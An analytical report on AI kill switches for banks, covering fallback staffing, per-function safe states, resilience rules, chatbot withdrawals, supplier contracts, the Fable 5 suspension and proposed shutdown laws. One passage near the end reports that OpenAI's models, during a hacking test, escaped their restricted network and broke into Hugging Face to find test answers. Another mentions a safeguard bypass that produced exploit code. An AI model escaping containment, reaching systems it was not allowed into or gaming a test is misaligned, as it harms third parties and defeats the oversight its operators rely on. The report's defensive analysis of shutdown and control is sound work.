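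Callbacks spare customers the wait, though they add no capacity, and some of the calls will turn out to be unnecessary. If half of the 1,360 customers in the second row got their answer from the restored assistant before anyone rang them, the backlog would take 34 hours to clear instead of 68.

These figures probably overstate the workload, because many of the questions the assistant usually handles would take a person less than six minutes. If 700 of the 800 contacts took three minutes each, the bank would need 45 people instead of 80, which is still nearly four times as many as it has.

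The bank doesn't have to serve everyone at once. If 40 contacts an hour involve a stolen card, suspected fraud or a missing payment, four staff can handle them. The bank should therefore use the opening menu to identify these emergencies first and send them to a separate queue.

### Why cutting staff weakens the switch

The 68 extra people would cost $2,040 an hour at $30 each, more than the $1,330 an hour the assistant saves, so no bank will pay them to sit idle. Banks will also be tempted to cut the existing team, since the assistant has taken over much of its work.

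Trust Bank, a digital bank in Singapore, halved the number of chats its staff handle by using a chatbot, according to Prabhudesai (2026) in *Trust Bank cuts human support chats by 50% with Gen-AI chatbot*. If a bank in that position also halved its team, switching off the chatbot would give each remaining person about twice the workload they had before it was introduced. Trust Bank also reported about 40% fewer complaints, so if it switched the chatbot off, its customers would lose a service that seems to have been working well.

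Job cuts also remove people who know how to do the work. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its 45 job cuts in 2025 and let the staff return. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and had helped test the chatbot's responses, chose not to, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. A bank that suddenly needed people to take over from a chatbot would want staff with her experience answering the phones.

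Klarna's pilot of remote agents with flexible hours suggests a cheaper way to keep staff in reserve. Its chief executive called it an "Uber type of setup" and said that some of the agents could be Klarna customers (Fortune (2025)). The pilot had only two agents at that point, too few to serve as a reserve. A bank that copied it would have to vet and train people in advance and give them working logins. It would also need to pay some of them to be on call, because workers who choose their own hours might not be available in an emergency.

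Staff levels also affect the decision to stop the AI. At the invented bank, a full stop costs $3,000 an hour, and the duty manager can justify one if a fault that makes every account action go wrong is at least 10% likely to be real. If staff cuts doubled that cost, the threshold would rise to 20%. If better menus and a trained reserve lowered the cost to $1,000 an hour, the threshold would fall to about 3%.

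### A safe state for each function

A bank needs a different safe state for each function, because refusing everything protects some customers at the expense of others.

| Function | Safe state | Who may be harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | Give prewritten answers and hold the rest for a person | Customers with unusual problems, or who struggle with menus |
| Blocking a stolen card | Allow the block once the customer confirms it | Someone who blocks the wrong card |
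| Fraud screening | Allow low-risk payments within limits and hold the riskiest | Victims of small frauds; genuine customers making large payments |
| Payments by the assistant | Hold them, and let customers pay through the ordinary screen | Customers who rely on the assistant to make payments |
| Credit decisions | Hold applications for a person | Applicants who need the money soon |

To answer customers' questions, the bank could also bring back the previous version of the assistant. Customers would notice little, and staff would avoid most of the surge. But this helps only if the latest update caused the fault. Knight Capital's staff made matters worse by acting on a guess like that. The supplier may also have retired the old version.

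Customers should be able to block a card through both a button in the app and a phone menu, neither of which uses the assistant. A mistaken block is embarrassing when paying at a till, but it is much easier to reverse than a theft. Unblocking a card is riskier and can wait for a member of staff.

Fraud screening is the hardest case. Bank of Ireland (2026) reported that its AI assessed one billion card transactions in 2025 and prevented €9.7 million of potential customer losses, an average of about 114,000 transactions and €1,100 of prevented losses an hour. If the bank had to switch the AI off and let every transaction through, customers would lose about €1,100 more an hour at the usual rate of fraud. Refusing every transaction would be worse if each refusal cost the customer more than about one cent, which it surely would.

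Letting every transaction through is riskier than average fraud figures suggest, because criminals who learned that the screening was off would try more fraud. A sensible compromise is fixed rules, such as allowing small purchases, asking for extra verification on larger ones, and holding large transfers to new recipients for a person to check.

A hold on a customer's account is safe only if someone can release it. *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026), from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, describes a customer, Isabel, whose $1,000 cryptocurrency purchase in July 2025 triggered her bank's fraud detection system. The bank blocked her card, restricted her internet banking and texted her to confirm the payment. She replied promptly but got her access back only after speaking to staff the next morning, and the same thing happened again in August.

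Isabel's bank had staff available by the morning. *Accounts Often Frozen for Weeks on Fraud False Positives, Says CFPB* (Grant, 2024) reported the CFPB's 2024 finding that customers of many US banks struggled to regain access to frozen accounts, sometimes for weeks, and that banks often hadn't told them about the freeze. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service was less critical in a case at the app-based bank Kroo, where an automated system wrongly flagged a genuine payment and staff then released it, "as was intended". But during a full shutdown of the AI, those staff may have hundreds of other customers waiting.

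Mistaken blocks can add to the queue. In December 2025, a customer in Taiwan whose bank had wrongly locked his account took revenge by splitting a counter withdrawal into 50 transactions, according to a news headline in the OECD's *Bank AI System Error Locks Customer Account, Triggers Public Backlash in Taiwan* (2025).

While credit applications wait for a person, the bank can let existing customers keep using overdrafts and card limits it has already approved.

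### A switch that interrupts everyone's payments

If every payment has to pass an AI fraud check and the check stops with no substitute, the payments stop too. Members of the AI Consortium, a forum run by the Bank of England and the FCA, discussed a similar danger in February. Its members come from banks, payment companies, technology firms and universities, and their views are not official policy.

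According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members questioned whether kill switches could unintentionally disrupt critical functions. Their example was a switch that shuts off one system but also impedes payments across the financial system. The minutes record no real case of this and don't explain how it would happen. It seems most plausible with a fraud check that many banks share, since switching off one bank's chatbot would hardly affect other banks' customers.

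A fault at one large bank can spread even when no kill switch has been used. On 16 November, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions, and the delays may have affected payments involving other banks (IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* (2026)). Chase later said processing had returned to normal.

Some members of the consortium thought predefined circuit breakers might suit certain high-risk uses. For example, a bank could decide in advance that if its AI payment screening develops a fault, it will pause only large transfers to new recipients and keep processing salaries, rent and card purchases. This protects the payment system better than a single switch that stops all payments.

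At the consortium's June meeting, members distinguished fast-moving problems from slow ones (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). An outage at a supplier could affect many firms within minutes. Similar errors at several firms might build up gradually and become visible only when someone compares the firms.

A supplier's outage could also defeat fallbacks that look adequate for each bank on its own. If ten banks have contracts with the same call-centre company for reserve staff, they may all need those staff on the same morning. Fixed menus are little use if they run on the same failed cloud service as the assistant. Sandle (2026) argues in *When banking AI meets cloud failure* that resilience means keeping control of the model when the infrastructure around it breaks, as well as keeping it accurate.

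### How long a service may be down

Banks in the EU and the UK also have to follow operational resilience rules, which cover how they prepare for and recover from disruption. At first these rules seem to conflict with a duty to switch off a faulty system quickly, because they require the bank to keep operating.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires a bank to set a target for how soon each function should work again, called a recovery time objective, taking into account how critical the function is. The bank must test its continuity plans at least once a year. DORA doesn't set a single maximum outage time for all banks.

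UK firms must identify their important business services and decide how much disruption to each one could occur before the harm became unacceptable. This limit, called an impact tolerance, must include a length of time, and each firm chooses its own figure. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

The UK limit applies to the service, not to the technology behind it. Suppose the invented bank sets a four-hour tolerance for disruption to payments. If it switches off the assistant for a whole day but customers can still pay through the ordinary screen, it stays within the tolerance. If it has removed that screen because the assistant made it redundant, switching off the assistant for more than four hours breaches the tolerance. Maintaining the old screen costs some money, but it makes the kill switch much easier to use.

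Stopping quickly can also help the bank stay within its tolerance. A payment service that sends money to the wrong people is arguably disrupted already, so if the bank debates for three hours before stopping the assistant, it may have used up three of the four hours its tolerance allows. DORA similarly requires firms to contain incidents and limit the damage as well as resume their services.

When the time limit is close, managers may want to restart the AI before the fault is repaired. Under FCA guidance, a firm should generally not try to stay within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to its clients or the market, or would breach another regulatory obligation. So the bank should leave the AI off and restore the service another way.

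### Chatbots that companies withdrew

In January 2024, the parcel company DPD disabled the AI element of its support chatbot after a system update. A customer, Ashley Beauchamp, couldn't get help with a missing parcel and persuaded the bot to swear and to write poems about how bad DPD was. DPD said it switched the AI off immediately, but the story had already spread on social media, where one post got 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*.

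DPD already had human operators on the phone and WhatsApp, and it could disable the AI element without closing the whole chat. The shutdown worked quite well, but it didn't help Beauchamp, who told ITV that he had heard nothing about his parcel (TechInformed).

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had a much worse fallback. Its chatbot, Tessa, gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders, including a target of losing one to two pounds a week. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May 2023, less than 24 hours after receiving screenshots from Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder.

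Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) shows that complaints about NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, began more than seven months before it was stopped. In October 2022, another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks. The text was quickly removed, but Tessa stayed online. Another problem arose early in 2023, and the response was again to fix one answer.

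Researchers had designed Tessa to use only prewritten replies. Cass, the company that ran it, later added a feature that could generate new ones. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change, while Cass said the change was part of their contract. Either way, the tests on the original version no longer showed that the system was safe.

NEDA had also decided to close its human helpline, which had operated for more than 20 years and heard from tens of thousands of people a year. When Tessa went offline, NEDA pointed people to a screening tool and a map of resources. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that NEDA's takedown statement did not indicate that a human-operated helpline would replace the bot. Someone in distress could therefore lose access to both the chatbot and the human helpline it was meant to replace.

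New York City took far longer to act. By April 2024, journalists had shown that its MyCity chatbot was telling businesses to break the law, but the city left it online (Offenhartz, 2024). An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) found that the chatbot still appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to end it, citing a cost of around half a million dollars, but his office had no date for taking it down (The Markup, 2026). The city could presumably have disabled the chatbot in minutes, so most of the delay of at least 21 months was time spent reaching a decision.

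Public withdrawals are harder to find in finance. In January 2025 Virgin Money apologised after its chatbot scolded a customer for using the word "virgin", apparently mistaking the bank's own name for an insult (Fortune, 2025). There was no report that the bank took the bot down. Commonwealth Bank restored jobs when it reversed course later that year, but there is no sign that it withdrew the voice bot.

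Banks' chatbots surely fail more often than this short list suggests, because a bank can switch off a feature and publicly call it maintenance. At the June meeting of the AI Consortium, members suggested standardising reports of AI incidents so that firms could learn from each other's failures. Such reports would also help reveal failures missing from this list.

A retailer provides a better recent example of what to do after switching off an AI. In July 2026 the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap e-mailed a customer a message with a typing error that implied the price per roll would more than double. When the customer queried this, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the company shut down the agent, sent the customer a correction and fixed the underlying cause. The company was still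 considering what role AI should have in customer support.

### Finding and compensating customers

After the payment fault described earlier, which lasted 4 hours and 46 minutes, the invented bank would have about 950 account actions to check, of which 29 went wrong. Checking all 950 by hand, at six minutes each, would take staff 95 hours. Software that compares each payment with the customer's confirmed instruction would find most of the errors in seconds, and staff could concentrate on the doubtful cases.

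Wrong answers are harder to trace. Over the same period the assistant would have held about 9,500 conversations. If 2% of them concerned the fee it was getting wrong, about 190 customers would need a correction. The bank should search the transcripts by topic rather than exact wording, because a generative system can express the same mistake in many ways. It should also write to customers who never complained, since those who believed the answer had no reason to complain.

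Switching off the AI may also have harmed people. The list should include customers who couldn't reach anyone to block a card, or whose rent payments the bank held for too long.

EU payment law generally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. A payment that the customer never agreed to should count as unauthorised even if the bank's own software made it. The refund won't cover every loss, so if a landlord charged the customer a late fee as a result, the bank should pay that too, and correct any missed payment on the customer's credit record. In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to put right foreseeable harm that they have caused to retail customers, even if the firm discovered the harm itself, with compensation where appropriate.

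### Telling the regulator

Under DORA, a bank must send its supervisor an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final one within a month of the intermediate report. If the incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must also tell those customers without undue delay.

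Leaving aside cyberattacks, an incident generally counts as major if it affects critical services and passes at least two thresholds. These include more than 10% of the service's customers being affected and more than two hours of downtime for systems that support a critical or important function. Oddly, stopping the whole assistant for three hours could pass both of these thresholds if it supports a critical function such as payments, even though the 29 wrong payments might pass neither.

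A bank could therefore avoid a report by leaving a faulty assistant running. That would be foolish, because a report is not a penalty, and a prompt stop is easier to explain than a long series of wrong payments. But supervisors could remove the temptation by saying clearly that they won't hold a reasonable precautionary stop against a firm.

A deliberate shutdown probably still falls within DORA's definition, which covers only unplanned events, because the fault that led to the shutdown was unplanned. UK banks have a broader duty to tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to be told. A bank that has switched off its main customer service channel because of misdirected payments should assume that this duty covers the shutdown.

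### Tests and approval before restart

Staff should reproduce the fault before they try to fix it. Otherwise they can't tell whether the repair worked or the conditions that caused the fault have gone away. After the repair, they should rerun the conversations and payments from the incident on a test copy, along with a larger set of ordinary ones, because fixing payments may break something else.

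The number of tests a bank needs depends on how rare an error it wants to rule out. If 3% of actions were still going wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 random tests would be about 5%. So 100 clean results are decent evidence that the error rate is now below 3%. To show that it is below 0.3%, the bank would need about 1,000 clean results. Payments sent to the wrong people should be much rarer than 3%, so 100 tests are not enough to check for them.

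The bank must also deal with the instructions it held during the stop. If the assistant restarts with two hours of payments waiting, it may send some that customers have since made by hand. Staff should clear or cancel the held payments before restarting the assistant, and it should have no access to them afterwards.

At least one of the two people who approve the restart should not report to the assistant's owner. Both approvers need a short written record of the fault's cause, the changes staff made, the tests staff ran and the affected customers staff haven't yet reached. If the supplier made the repair, the bank should also run its own tests. If nobody has found the cause, the approvers should not turn payments back on, although they might reasonably let the assistant answer questions.

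A gradual restart limits the damage if the tests missed something. The assistant could only answer questions at first, then carry out 10% of its usual actions, or 20 an hour, while a person checks each one. At that rate, it would take 50 hours to check 1,000 actions. The bank should keep its reserve staff on call throughout, because it may have to switch the assistant off again.

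## Stop controls held by customers, suppliers and governments

Even after a bank approves the restart of its AI, others can stop it. Customers can block payments from their own accounts, a supplier can withdraw the model, and a government can order the supplier to withdraw it. The bank stays accountable for the service in each case, including when another company owns the model.

### The customer's Stop Switch

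On 23 November 2026 the RBI published draft rules that would require every bank to offer customers a "Stop Switch" to block outgoing payments from their account with one tap. The RBI is taking comments until 14 December 2026 and plans for the requirement to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Mithun MK's *RBI draft mandates 'Stop Switch' to curb payment fraud*. The rules would be binding Directions, whereas the kill switch for a bank's own AI appears only in guidance. Indian banks may therefore have a firmer duty to let customers stop payments than to be able to stop their own AI assistants.

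The Stop Switch would block:

- any new payment that the customer initiates;
- new payment mandates and standing instructions, which are orders to pay regularly;
- registration of the account on new third-party apps for UPI, India's instant payment system.

Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) explains that existing mandates and standing instructions would continue. Loan instalments and charges that the bank collects itself would also continue, and the account could still receive money.

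The RBI designed these measures to counter fraud, and it is less obvious what the Stop Switch would do about a customer's own AI agent. Suppose a customer lets an agent on their phone pay bills, and it starts paying the wrong people. Using the Stop Switch would block every new payment, whoever or whatever made it, so it matters much less that the bank may be unable to tell the agent's payments from the customer's, the difficulty that the RBI's Swaminathan raised.

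The switch can't recover money that the agent has already sent. It also leaves existing payment instructions in place, so if the agent set up a monthly transfer to the wrong person yesterday, the transfer will still go out unless the customer finds and cancels it separately. And if the agent has moved money to a digital wallet at another company, it can keep spending from there.

Turning payments back on would require authentication at least as strong as the customer used to turn them off. That may be too weak where agents are involved. If one tap in an open banking app is enough to turn payments off, an agent that controls the app might be able to turn them back on, perhaps just to pay outstanding bills. A bank should ask for something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint. MK reports that banks could also add a cooling period.

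The draft's lesser-known controls may be more useful than the Stop Switch against a faulty agent. Customers could cap the size of each payment, the amount that goes to one recipient and the total for a day, or choose hours when a channel stays off. Suppose an agent sends a wrong payment of $20 every ten minutes from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., while the customer is asleep and cannot use the Stop Switch. Without limits, the customer loses $960 over 48 payments. A daily limit of $100 that resets at midnight would cut the loss to $200, and closing the channel overnight would prevent it.

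The customer's Stop Switch should also apply to the bank's own assistant. If the assistant makes a payment that the customer never requested, a bank could argue that the customer didn't initiate it and that the block therefore doesn't apply. The invented bank can avoid this perverse result by having its payment system check the Stop Switch before sending anything the assistant submits.

Offering the switch should not make customers responsible for failing to press it in time. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that banks must still prevent fraud and compensate victims. The draft also widens the definition of a bank's own negligence in fraud cases from 1 January 2027. But a mistake by an agent that the customer had authorised to pay may not count as fraud, and it is unclear who would bear that loss.

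### What a bank controls when it rents a model

Suppose the invented bank rents its assistant's model from an AI company and reaches it over the internet. The bank can cut that connection at any time, and it still controls the gateway and the payment system. But it can't force the supplier to keep the model running, and it has no technical means of preventing an outage or an unannounced update.

An update can be hard to notice because the product keeps its name. The US company Anthropic added a stricter safety filter to its Fable 5 model when it returned the model to service in July 2026 after a suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks more harmless coding requests than before and sends blocked requests to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced the change and tells users when a request is redirected, but a firm that had tested Fable 5 in June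 would still have found another model answering some of the same requests in July. A contract that fixes the version of a model should therefore also cover the filters around it.

As well as audit and exit rights, the RBI's June draft on model risk asks for technical documentation and continuity provisions in supplier contracts, according to Indusface's *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control*, a blog post by a security company. In practice, a bank needs more specific terms:

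| Term | What to ask for | Its limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Months of warning before the supplier retires a model, and time to test any planned change | An outage or a government order may come without warning |
| Fixed versions | The right to stay on a tested version, filters included, until the bank has tested the next one | The supplier may have to fix a security flaw at once |
| Incident reports | A message within hours of finding a fault, even if another customer found it first | The supplier has to notice the fault |
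| Audit | Test results, records of changes and evidence from shutdown drills | A small bank may have to accept a report written for all customers |
| Exit | Help with moving, the return of data, and continued service in the meantime | It does not supply a replacement |

Incident reports are probably the easiest of these to get and the easiest to undervalue. If a supplier learns at noon that an update makes its model misread account numbers, and tells a bank at 1 p.m., the bank can disable payments before enough complaints arrive to trigger its own alarms.

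Large banks can negotiate contract terms such as notice of model updates, but a small co-operative bank may be offered a standard contract that it can't change. It can still decide what to connect to the model. A bank that can't get notice of updates could let the model answer questions without giving it access to payments.

### The price of a second model

A contract can entitle a bank to compensation for losing a model, but the bank still needs another model, or enough staff, to do the work. To keep a second model ready, the bank needs an account with another supplier and has to adapt its instructions and tools to that model. It also has to test the model, instructions and tools together, and repeat the tests whenever any of them changes. The two models will make different mistakes, so a notice that warns customers about the first model's mistakes on fees may need to warn them about something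 else when the second is in use.

Staff at the invented bank spend six minutes on each of 1,000 test actions, which takes 100 hours and costs $3,000. Repeating the tests monthly costs $36,000 a year. If two engineers at $150,000 each maintain the second model, the total is $336,000 a year before the supplier's charges. A full stop costs this bank $3,000 an hour, so the second model covers that total if it prevents 112 hours of stoppage a year, just under five days.

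Few banks would expect that much downtime in an ordinary year. A cheaper arrangement is to use the second model only for answering questions, which needs much less testing, and let customers make payments through the ordinary screen. Sending the second model a small share of live conversations, say 100 of the 2,000 an hour, also helps the bank find problems such as an expired password before an emergency.

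A back-up supplier is less useful if many other banks have chosen the same one. Suppose 60 banks use supplier A, 20 banks of similar size use supplier B, and all 60 have named B as their back-up. If A fails, B faces four times its usual demand. A bank can pay B to reserve capacity, and should check that B doesn't resell A's model or run it in the same data centres. A bank can't see how many others have the same plan, but a supervisor can ask them all.

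A bank could also run a model on its own servers. No supplier could then switch it off remotely or change it without warning, but the bank would have to pay for the hardware, secure the model and test updates itself.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, in or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

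The suspension affected Americans as well as users outside the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit code.

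David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, disagreed. He posted that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused (quoted in American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). Anthropic's account has more technical detail, but the company had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. Its complaint about the process is easier to accept, since the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and customers had no warning.

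The government let some US organisations back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did so subject to negotiated conditions. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after about 19 days. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had no fixed date for regaining access and may have waited longer, which matters for banks that buy AI that way.

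### What the suspension did to financial firms

American Banker covered the order but named no bank whose customer service it had disrupted. A simple explanation is that Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and few banks would connect customers to a model that new. Anyone using an older Anthropic model could keep using it.

The loss was clearer in security work. JPMorganChase, for example, belonged to the group using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The effect on British banks is less clear because they had no access to lose. Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026) reported on 29 May, two weeks before the order, that they were still waiting and that Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England suspected a political hold-up in Washington. In July, after Anthropic had begun offering Mythos 5 abroad, Euronext carried a report that UK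 banks still lacked it. The June order may have prolonged their wait.

In the longer term, the order affected how banks choose suppliers. *Risk.net* reported in *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* that banks outside the United States were looking for more suppliers because they feared access to the best models could end abruptly. Some European regulators had also privately raised concerns about dependence on a few suppliers.

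If the invented bank had depended on Fable 5 with no substitute, a full stop of 19 days at $3,000 an hour would have cost it almost $1.4 million, about four times the yearly cost of its second model. The bank could have avoided most of this loss without a second supplier by going back to an older Anthropic model, provided it had kept one tested. A second supplier is worth its extra cost mainly as protection against an outage, a failed company or an order that covers all of one company's models. If both suppliers are American, a broad enough US order could stop both.

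The nationality rule would have been harder for a bank to handle than a plain shutdown. A bank's customers include foreign nationals, and its records may not identify them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Refusing a bank's assistant to some customers because of their nationality could easily conflict with discrimination law.

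### Proposals for a shutdown power

Export controls are an awkward way to stop a dangerous AI system because they depend more on who uses it than on what it does. Anthropic objected to the June order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems through a transparent legal process. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed powers that deal with shutdowns directly.

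Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would mainly require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so.

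The British proposal, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked on the text with the campaign group ControlAI.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment NC12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What an order could stop | AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Data centres, or AI systems that they use or deploy |
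| What would justify it | A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend | A compromise of important computer systems, at least partly due to AI, that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who would decide | Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials | The Secretary of State, who must report to Parliament within seven days |
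| Sanction for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Criminal offence |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In a House committee | Not law |

The US figures come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the definition of a loss-of-control scenario comes from Rozen's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current term ends in early January. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November, which may help him reintroduce it in the next Congress if it lapses.

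The case for the US bill rests largely on an incident that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the legislation. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their restricted network through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test answers. A developer whose valuable model harms another company might hesitate to stop it or to tell anyone about the problem. Giving an outside authority the power to order a stop is a reasonable answer to that conflict of interest.

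The bill might not have applied to this incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing, whereas the breach began during a test, with an unreleased model. The income threshold could create another gap. If it applies to each model separately, the government could not use the law to stop the newest and least familiar systems, because they have no earnings from the previous year. The bill would probably not have covered the Fable 5 dispute either, since that was about people misusing a model that did what they asked.

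In the UK, Sobel and ControlAI argue that ministers need a last resort against threats such as coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The amendment's most practical provisions would require data centre operators, before any emergency, to set up secure channels for receiving an order and to practise carrying it out. After a shutdown, operators could not reopen until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Firms could ask the High Court to cancel some emergency measures or award compensation, but this right belongs to the "operator or provider", which may not include a bank that only rents servers.

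The government had not endorsed the idea in May, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*. The Commons debated the bill on 16 June, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, has proposed similar powers in the Lords. Parliament appears to have adopted neither version.

### When a shutdown order reaches essential services

An order to close a whole data centre could cause some of the damage it is meant to prevent. The UK amendment counts large-scale disruption to essential services as a catastrophic risk, and the building may also hold a bank's payment system, a hospital's records and hundreds of websites that have nothing to do with the faulty AI. Ministers could choose to stop only the AI systems, but the amendment does not require them to try that first.

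If an order stops only AI systems, the invented bank's customers lose the assistant but can still pay through the ordinary screen. If it closes the data centre that also holds the ordinary screen and the fixed menus, they lose the fallback too. The bank should therefore keep its fallback in a different data centre from its AI. Closing a data centre might also fail to stop the AI, because a British power to close buildings doesn't cover a model that runs abroad. An expert quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* says British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

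Supporters of a broad power can fairly reply that sorting out exemptions takes time. If an AI system is disrupting the electricity grid, losing banking chatbots for a day is a minor harm by comparison, and Knight Capital's losses show what can happen while people look for a precise repair. Exempting banks could also be a mistake because, if the model itself is dangerous, leaving it running in an agent that makes payments would be especially risky.

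It would be better to settle most of this before an emergency. Suppliers could label the customers that use a model for essential services. An order to slow the model down could then exempt those customers if the model is safe enough to keep using. The US bill would allow slowdowns as well as shutdowns, but without such labels a slowdown would still affect essential services along with other uses. If the supplier halved everyone's capacity, for example, the invented bank would have to find another way to handle 1,000 conversations an hour.
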